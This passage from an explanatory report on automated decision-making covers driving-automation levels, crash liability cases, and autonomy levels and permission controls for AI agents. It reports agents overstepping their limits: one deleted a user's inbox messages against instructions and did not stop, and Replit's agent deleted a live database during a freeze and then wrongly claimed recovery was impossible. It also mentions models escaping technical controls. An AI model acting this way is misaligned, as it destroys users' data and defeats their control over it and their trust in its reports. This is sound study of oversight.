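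Courts and regulators elsewhere have acted on individual cases. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about €492,000 after automated systems rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit and the company failed to explain the refusals properly. These cases show that a regulator or court can check whether a human review was more than a formality, though each case began with people who suspected that a machine had made the decision.

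New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates before using the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20/30, or 0.67. The law does not set a ratio below which the employer must stop using the tool.

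The city's rules narrowed the law's scope. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgment. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the score 33% of the weight, the interview 34% and the CV 33%, even if the score often determines the choice between candidates with similar interviews.

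In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that their managers kept enough discretion to be exempt. Because employers make that judgment themselves and need not publish it, an outsider can't distinguish an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

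The city's enforcement did little to settle the matter. In an audit published in December 2025, New York State's comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well, because rejected candidates who receive no notice usually cannot know that a tool scored them. If employers had to register every scoring tool, including those they consider exempt, inspectors would have a list to check.

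## Driving automation

Rules for automated cars divide work between a person and a machine more precisely than most rules on automated decisions, because a car can crash within seconds if each is relying on the other to watch the road. Most engineers and many lawmakers use the vocabulary of J3016, a standard from the engineers' association SAE International. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2026), came out in September and has six levels, from 0 to 5. The previous edition (SAE International, 2021) explains the underlying terms in detail.

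### The parts of a driver's work

The 2021 edition divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort. Strategic effort includes choosing a destination and a route. Tactical effort includes deciding when to overtake, and operational effort includes the tiny steering corrections that keep a car in its lane. The standard's "dynamic driving task" leaves out the strategic part and consists of:

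- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing a response
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- signalling to others with lights, the horn or gestures.

The third and fourth items together are called "object and event detection and response". For example, a system detects a shape at the roadside, classifies it as a cyclist and moves over to leave room.

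The "fallback" is what happens when something fails or the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for. A person may take over the driving, or either the person or the system may bring the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. These conditions can include road type, weather, speed and time of day. For example, a system might work only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather.

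| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical skilled person could drive |

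J3016 is a replacement definition because its levels depend on which parts of the driver's work the system has taken over. The 2021 edition uses the word "automation" because a dictionary defines it as using devices "to replace human labor". The system must do the work on a sustained basis, so a car whose only automation is automatic emergency braking remains at level 0. The brake intervenes only for a moment, and the driver's job stays the same. An authority definition might well include automatic emergency braking, because it can stop a car without anyone's approval.

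The person's role changes most between levels 2 and 3. Level 2 requires "continual driver supervision," according to the new edition's short description of it. At level 3, a person has to drive only after an alert or an obvious vehicle malfunction.

The levels describe how work is meant to be divided between the person and the system, which may be very different from what happens on the road. A person who falls asleep at level 3, for example, still has the role of taking over when necessary. An inspector can't measure a level conclusively, because the manufacturer assigns it according to what it designed the system to do. A higher level also doesn't mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 system that copes with rain and mixed traffic on open roads is much harder to build.

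J3016 imposes no duties, but laws can base duties on its levels. California, for example, requires a permit to test systems of level 3 and above on public roads. Tesla has classified its Full Self-Driving software as level 2, which keeps it outside that requirement as long as a driver supervises. Classifying systems by the manufacturer's intentions is convenient for engineers, but it gives a regulator little protection against a company that overestimates how well drivers supervise.

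Ordinary readers may also misunderstand the levels. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of driving terminology, found a gap between J3016 and its users in both clarity and the topics covered. It also found that a clearly better system is hard to propose. The new descriptions of the levels, which spell out when a person must supervise or drive, may help.

### Why SAE avoids the word "autonomous"

According to the 2021 edition, robotics and AI researchers long used "autonomous" for systems with "the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". This definition combines capability with authority, much as the Defense Science Board's does. People later applied the word to whole vehicles, and it came to mean little more than "automated". Some people now use it only for level 5, others use it for every level, and some US states use it for roughly level 3 and above.

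SAE has two further objections to calling cars "autonomous". A car that needs data from other vehicles or roadside equipment is "cooperative" rather than self-sufficient. In law, "autonomy" means self-government, which even the most advanced car lacks because it runs on algorithms and goes where its user sends it.

An example in the 2021 edition of J3016 shows how authority can be divided even at level 4. A driverless car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Under J3016, the car still performs the entire driving task because the assistant only gives advice and doesn't steer or brake. But the assistant's judgment determined whether the car proceeded, so the assistant had effective authority over that decision. If that judgment had been wrong and someone had been hurt,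 investigators would need to know much more than the car's level.

### The United Kingdom's self-driving test

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it is designed or adapted to travel "autonomously" using a particular feature, and can do so "safely and legally". *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that a vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls its motion and no driver is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. The Act covers Great Britain but not Northern Ireland.

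The British test is closer to an authority definition than J3016 is, because it depends on whether a person is still in a position to control what the car does next. A car with a human on the loop falls outside the British category, but a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The two rules differ because they have different purposes. The Pentagon's label brings extra review, which a supervised weapon may need. The British label relieves a driver of responsibility, which would be dangerous if the car still needed that driver to watch the road.

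Responsibility moves to a company called the authorised self-driving entity, which must be of good repute and financial standing and able to carry out its obligations, according to law firm CMS's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase quoted in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Each authorisation also specifies whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take over when the feature has finished its part of the journey.

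While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence arising from how the vehicle drives. They lose that protection if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Regulators can penalise the company or suspend its authorisation, though the driver's speeding fine does not automatically pass to it. Withholding safety information can be a crime. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

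Drivers cannot rely on most of this yet. The self-driving test is in Part 1 of the Act, which the official text labels "prospective", and the main scheme does not appear to have taken effect by early December 2026. The government says it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under separate permits.

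### One motorway journey at two levels

Suppose two cars have identical cameras, radar and computers. One has a level 2 motorway feature and the other a level 3 feature authorised under the British scheme, once that is in force. Both travel for half an hour at 110 kilometres an hour, or about 31 metres a second. A mattress falls from a van, and roadworks later hide the lane markings.

| Situation | Level 2 | Level 3 |
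|---|---|---|
| Clear road | The driver watches constantly | The system watches, while the person stays awake and able to take over |
| Mattress in the lane | The driver must notice it and act if the car doesn't | The system must detect it and respond |
| Roadworks | The driver must notice that the system is losing the lane, perhaps without a warning | The system must alert the person and keep driving for at least several seconds |
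| Burst tyre | The driver must respond | The person must notice and respond, even without an alert |
| Crash while the system is steering | The driver normally answers for the driving | The company answers to the regulator, and the user is generally not liable for the driving |
| Crash after the person has taken over | The driver answers | The person answers as the driver |

If a level 2 driver and a level 3 user each read a dashboard message for five seconds, both cars travel 155 metres. Although the sensors in both cars detected the same road, the level 2 driver has neglected the job of supervising the car throughout, while the level 3 user has done nothing wrong.

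The level 3 car could still be more dangerous, because nobody is watching for the hazards its system misses. If level 2 drivers catch 80% of the hazards the system misses, the level 3 system would have to miss 80% fewer to be as safe. If they are inattentive and catch only 10%, it would have to miss 10% fewer. A company should therefore need strong evidence before it sells the same equipment at level 3, and a regulator should ask how well real drivers supervise it at level 2.

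### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was responsible for watching the road and taking control when necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path properly. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

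The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to such an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact, with perhaps four metres to go. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's maker, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other while Uber's software was driving.

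Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the board concluded that she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

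J3016 and the British Act classify this car differently. Uber was developing the software to drive without supervision, and the 2021 edition of J3016 states that a test car with a level 4 design is level 4 even if a test driver supervises it. Under the British test, the car was not travelling autonomously, because Vasquez's job was to monitor it and intervene immediately. The British test is better for establishing who had to monitor the car, while J3016 is better for deciding whether Uber's perception software needed an outside test, since the company had given it the whole job of detecting and responding to pedestrians.

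### Benavides v. Tesla

Another fatal crash, on 25 April 2019, involved a car sold to the public. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 100 kilometres an hour (Carrier Management, 2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

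In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable the driver's inattention. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together are Tesla's third of about $129 million in compensation. It added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims.

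There is less official detail about the system's perception than for Tempe, because a jury doesn't explain a crash as an investigator would. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that data from the car showed no order to take over, and that its map marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. In 2024, after investigating hundreds of Autopilot crashes, the US road safety regulator concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention had been too weak for what the system let them do.

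Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision released on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla had argued that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The company had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

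The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies filed a brief on 9 July objecting that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the Chamber's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce what Tesla owes from about $243 million to about $170 million. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

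### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. She compared the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the moral and legal damage, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. Much of the later discussion focused on their mistakes.

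The criminal case over the Tempe crash fits this pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had not chosen the one-second delay, switched off Volvo's automatic braking or removed the second crew member. People are also bad at the job she had, because a driver who watches a mostly reliable machine for hours has little to do until they must intervene.

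But Vasquez did have some control. She could have put the phone away, and the safety board thought an attentive person could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Elish's argument is more convincing as an account of how the blame was divided than as a reason to excuse the driver. It would be much stronger for a driver who watched the road and waited for the software's alert, because nobody can react with 0.2 seconds of warning.

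The verdict against Tesla shows that courts can also shift some of the blame back to the manufacturer. The jury still assigned most of the fault to McGee, which seems fair, and the verdict came more than six years after the crash. A driver or victim with less money for lawyers and technical experts might not have got that far.

The best reply to Elish is that the law can transfer responsibility before a crash happens. If a company declares that nobody needs to watch, and a regulator agrees, the person in the seat can't be held responsible for failing to supervise. The company then has a strong reason to improve the software, since it can no longer blame an inattentive driver. The British Act takes this approach, which would probably prevent many of the injustices that concern Elish.

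The transfer doesn't help a level 2 driver, who remains responsible. A company can keep its product at level 2 and still encourage customers to trust it as if it were level 3. The Act's restrictions on marketing address part of this problem, but 10,000 uneventful kilometres may lead a driver to over-trust a car as easily as an advertisement would.

The handover is the other weak point. Suppose a level 3 car gives its user ten seconds to take over before roadworks. The user grabs the wheel after eight seconds and hits a barrier one second later. They were formally driving, but they may not yet have understood the new lane layout. If legal responsibility depends only on who held the wheel, the user becomes the crumple zone again for that second. Investigators should also consider whether the warning gave a normal person enough time, and the company should have to keep the data needed to check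 this.

### Software without a road

Several parts of the driving model would suit software that works in offices or on the internet. J3016 classifies the feature in use instead of the whole product, which would suit such software because the same program may draft an email under supervision and pay an invoice alone. Another part is specifying who watches, who takes over and how much warning they get. An authorised company could also accept responsibility for a named function, such as reconciling a firm's accounts, while it runs without supervision.

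The levels themselves are harder to transfer, although researchers have proposed similar ones for software agents. J3016 works because driving consists of a few tasks that hardly change from trip to trip. A general-purpose program may write code and then negotiate with a supplier, and no fixed list of human work covers both. The standard of a careful and competent driver also has no obvious equivalent for such varied work.

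Operating conditions cause a similar problem. A car can often detect that it is leaving the motorway or that snow has covered the lane markings. A program with a browser can move from a company's own website to a stranger's in one click, and the new page may contain instructions written to mislead it. An organisation can create boundaries by limiting which sites, files and accounts the program can reach. These limits restrict the program more reliably than a description of its intended use, but they also make it less useful.

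Stopping is also less safe for some software than for a car, which is usually past the main danger once it has stopped on the hard shoulder. A program that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave them split between the old and new systems, with doctors unable to find records in either. Before such a program runs alone, its operator needs a way to undo the completed steps or a person who knows how to finish the rest.

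## AI agents and the permissions they are given

J3016 grades a driving system by the parts of the driver's work it takes over. This is harder to do for an AI agent, whose tasks may range from booking flights to editing databases. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead grades agents by the user's remaining role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without the user's involvement, so its definition is based on the authority to act.

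### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues use the example of a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level of autonomy.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page | The agent acts only on request or after approval |
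| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent agree a plan and divide the tasks | The user can edit the agent's work or take over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user about sources and priorities | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or approval for an important action | The user approves or refuses |
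| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | The user has an activity log and an emergency off switch |

This scale puts the approver at level 4 of 5, because the agent has already made the plan and most of the smaller choices when it asks for approval. Sheridan and Verplank put a computer that waits for approval lower, at level 5 of 10. A level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The approver has formal authority over the format but sees only one option, at least until they reject it.

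Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if its autonomy is high because it runs all day unsupervised. An agent that has a browser and a terminal but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

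Tests of AI autonomy often fail to separate what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of autonomy test capability. One scale it reprints runs from systems that can do "a single automated task" to systems that do every task without oversight. An agent that paid a company's invoices without oversight could rank at the bottom of that scale, because paying invoices is only one task.

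The argument is convincing about developers, who can add an approval step to almost any agent, but it accounts less fully for users, who can often switch that step off.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company would issue them as follows:

1. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent will not exceed a certain level.
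2. The certifier runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent behaves as described, the certifier issues a certificate that other developers and agents can read.
4. If the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change, the developer applies for renewal.

A new tool for editing databases would therefore require a renewal even if the model stayed the same. This would help with a weakness in the EU's assessment of general-purpose models, which is that a customer may connect a model to a terminal after its evaluation. But the certifier would have to learn about tools that customers add, as well as those the developer adds.

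Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a helper gives approvals, then advice, and then more direct help until it passes. For example, if the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice would be level 3.

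This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which differs from how much it does without asking. An agent that fails 45% of its tasks and never consults anyone still acts alone, and it may be more dangerous than a competent agent at level 5. A certifier should also record what the agent does without approval on the tasks it fails.

Feng and colleagues recognise that a difference in level may mean little in practice. If a level 4 agent can earn money on its own after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that needs no approval. They also leave open how to stop approvers from agreeing to requests without properly checking them.

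### The autonomy coefficient and hidden workers

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, worry about the opposite problem, in which people do far more of the work than customers know. They define a coefficient:

α = decisions made by the AI alone ÷ all decisions

A decision still counts as the AI's own if people only check it later or occasionally. Mairittha and colleagues say that a supposed AI product with an α below 0.5 depends on people doing the AI's job, and that a good product's α should settle between 0.8 and 1.

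Suppose a company sells software that it says reads invoices automatically, but workers in another country secretly type in 700 of every 1,000 invoices. The software handles the other 300, so α, the share of invoices it handles, is 0.3. If computing costs €0.01 for every invoice and a worker costs €1 for each one typed, the workers cost €700 of the €710 total. The customer is paying mostly for manual typing and may have sent confidential invoices to strangers.

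This deception seems to happen. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed purchases that the company said its AI was making. If the allegations are true, Nate's α was close to zero.

Mairittha and colleagues tested the coefficient on one product. It scored 0.38, and people accounted for more than 90% of the cost of its decisions. Its successor first scored 0.45 and reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. They acknowledge that one case can't establish a general threshold, and that medicine and aviation may need more human oversight regardless of a product's score.

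The coefficient measures whether software replaces human work, but not the consequences of the software's decisions. Software that reads scans has an α of 0 if a doctor always decides on its findings, while the fixed rule that suspends late claimants' payments has an α of 1. A company could also raise its software's score by removing reviewers who catch errors.

Mairittha and colleagues would run two tests before launch. The first measures the share of answers that the AI gives with high confidence, so a system that is confident but wrong could pass it. The second measures how often the AI agrees with people who have not seen its answers. If they disagree on 150 of 1,000 invoices, the score is 0.85. This comparison can reveal mistakes, as long as the people are usually right.

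The coefficient would be useful in an advertisement or a report to investors. It would be a poor basis for assigning safety duties if lower scores brought more duties, because the systems that most often act alone would then have the fewest.

### How organisations grant authority

Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI is some of the most practical guidance on agents. The government launched it in January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

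IMDA's revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. A programming agent that can search every file by itself but cannot change any has a small action-space and considerable autonomy. One that can edit files and browse the web, but needs approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy.

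If the office manager of a dental clinic gives an agent her password so it can order supplies, the supplier's records will show the agent's orders as hers, and the agent will be able to do anything on the site that she can. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. The records should also show whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular person.

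The agent also needs credentials, the digital keys that give it access to other systems. IMDA advises limiting credentials to a set time or session and to the minimum access the task requires (the principle of least privilege). The clinic's agent needs the stock list and the supplier's catalogue but not patients' records. It should never have more access than the person who authorised it.

A credential can include a spending limit. Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank account numbers.

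Other limits depend on whether someone can undo an action. Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical it is for a person to review each step. About 60% are simple requests such as password resets, which its agent handles without an engineer. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

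IMDA would require human approval for irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, and would let users add their own rules, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action. Requests for approval should be short and clear. Tencent's programming agent, for example, explains in plain language what a complicated command will do.

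The clinic could write all these limits into the agent's instructions, but IMDA prefers controls that block an action whatever the model tries to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. No other software enforced her instruction. Technical controls are harder to get around, although some models have broken out of those too.

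### Delegation to further agents

An agent may pass part of its task to other agents, and whoever receives an order from the last one needs to know that a person authorised it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed using three linked digital tokens: one identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records what the user has authorised the agent to do. The method extends existing internet standards that let an app, for example, read someone's calendar without learning their password. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on applying existing identity and access standards to agents.

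A supplier could use these tokens to check that the agent works for the clinic, but not whether the order is sensible. Spending limits also become harder to enforce as the chain of delegation gets longer. Suppose the manager lets her agent spend €1,000 a month. The agent starts five others to buy gloves, masks, fillings, cleaning products and paper, and passes its full limit to each. Each of the five can prove that it may spend €1,000, so together they can spend €5,000.

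IMDA says authority should generally not be transferable. That rule would prevent this, but it would also stop the main agent from delegating any purchases. The clinic could instead divide the €1,000 among the five agents or check each payment against a shared balance. IMDA acknowledges that current access systems do not work well for agents that create further agents.

### How much autonomy users give

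Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic followed complete sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. It also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers built on its models, but could not link them into sessions.

People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

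Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action (being "in the loop"), while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (being "on the loop"). Anthropic therefore advises governments against requiring approval for every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, because approvals slow down its product. Still, the higher interruption rate is some evidence that experienced users are paying attention. The rate doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments, and they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

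Among customers' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions, and checks by Anthropic's staff found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. This is a problem for autonomy certificates. If a user can turn off approvals after 50 sessions, either the certificate has to describe the agent with approvals off or the developer has to lock the setting.

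### Whether users read approval requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

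More than half of the respondents would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only show that the user is tired. They also want software to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

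Even a user who reads an agent's permission request carefully may not understand what it allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. Uninformative requests contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever commands the file contains.

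Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of people's attention to approval requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by another AI model blocked 89% of the same commands.

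The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing a feature it wanted to make the default. But the gap is large, and customers approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people for confirmation does not make them safe, but notes that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands. Another option is a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from everything they could damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

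Yan's experiment suggests that finding a questionable action is only part of the problem. The experiment had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to allow or refuse each action. For the second group, a model allowed routine actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

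The first group blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, the second 54% and the third 40%. In the second group, the model had referred all seven to the user, so that group's failures happened after the user had been warned. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call that nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. But 17 of the 23 people in the third group who were asked about private messages let the agent read them, which is harder to explain. The participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw only 18 actions, described in plain language.

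### One purchasing agent under three settings

The dental clinic's agent places 500 orders a month. Of these, 450 are small, averaging €40, and 50 are large, averaging €1,500. The agent gets the product or quantity wrong in 2% of each kind, or nine small orders and one large one. Assume the clinic loses the full price of a wrong order. Assume also that a clerk who reviews all 500 orders catches 20% of the errors, while one who reviews only the 50 large orders catches 80% of the errors in those.

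| | Suggests only | Buys within limits | Buys freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Finds offers but cannot pay | Pays up to €100 an order and €20,000 a month, and asks about larger orders | Pays for anything with the clinic's card |
| User's role | Operator | Approver | Observer |
| Orders to review | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| Review time, at two minutes each | Nearly 17 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | None |
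| Expected monthly loss | €1,488 | €660 | €1,860 |

The middle setting allows slightly more wrong orders than the first, 9.2 compared with 8, but costs less than half as much, because the clerk has time to check the expensive ones. It also limits the damage from a rare, large mistake. If the agent orders 1,000 boxes of gloves instead of ten, the €100 limit holds the payment until the clerk has looked at it.

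The result depends on the clerk's attention. If the clerk caught 80% of the errors in all 500 orders, the loss in the first setting would fall to €372, making that setting the cheapest if wages are excluded.

A definition based on the human work replaced would treat the three settings the same. A definition based on authority to act that exempts systems needing approval for every action would cover the second setting but not the first, even though the second loses less money. This definition would work better if it also considered how much an agent can spend or damage without approval.

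### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, posted publicly about building an app with an AI agent from the programming company Replit. On the ninth day, despite his instructions to freeze all changes, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then generated a message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and succeeded. Another message said that the agent had "panicked", which is not good evidence of what caused the deletion.

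Lemkin had told the agent it no longer had permission to make changes, but the system still allowed it to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones and worked on a mode in which users could plan with the agent but it could not change anything.

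A definition based on the human work replaced would have counted the agent as autonomous from the first day, because it did a programmer's work. That might have led to a useful test of how well it followed instructions. But the definition would also cover an agent that could reach only a test copy of the database, where the same command would have done Lemkin almost no harm.

Defining autonomy by authority would have identified the danger more precisely, provided that authority meant the agent's actual access. An inspector could have checked the agent's settings and found that it could delete live records without anyone's approval. A definition based on the user's instructions would not have covered this danger, because the agent officially had no authority to change anything during the freeze.

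The five user roles would have helped little by themselves. Lemkin exchanged messages with the agent throughout the project, which looks more like collaboration than observation, yet the agent could still delete everything with one command. Feng and colleagues would count access to the database as agency, so a certificate would have to cover the agent's tools as well as its autonomy level. The autonomy coefficient would have been even less useful, because a deletion nobody approved counts as a decision the AI made alone and raises the score.

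### Harm from many permitted steps

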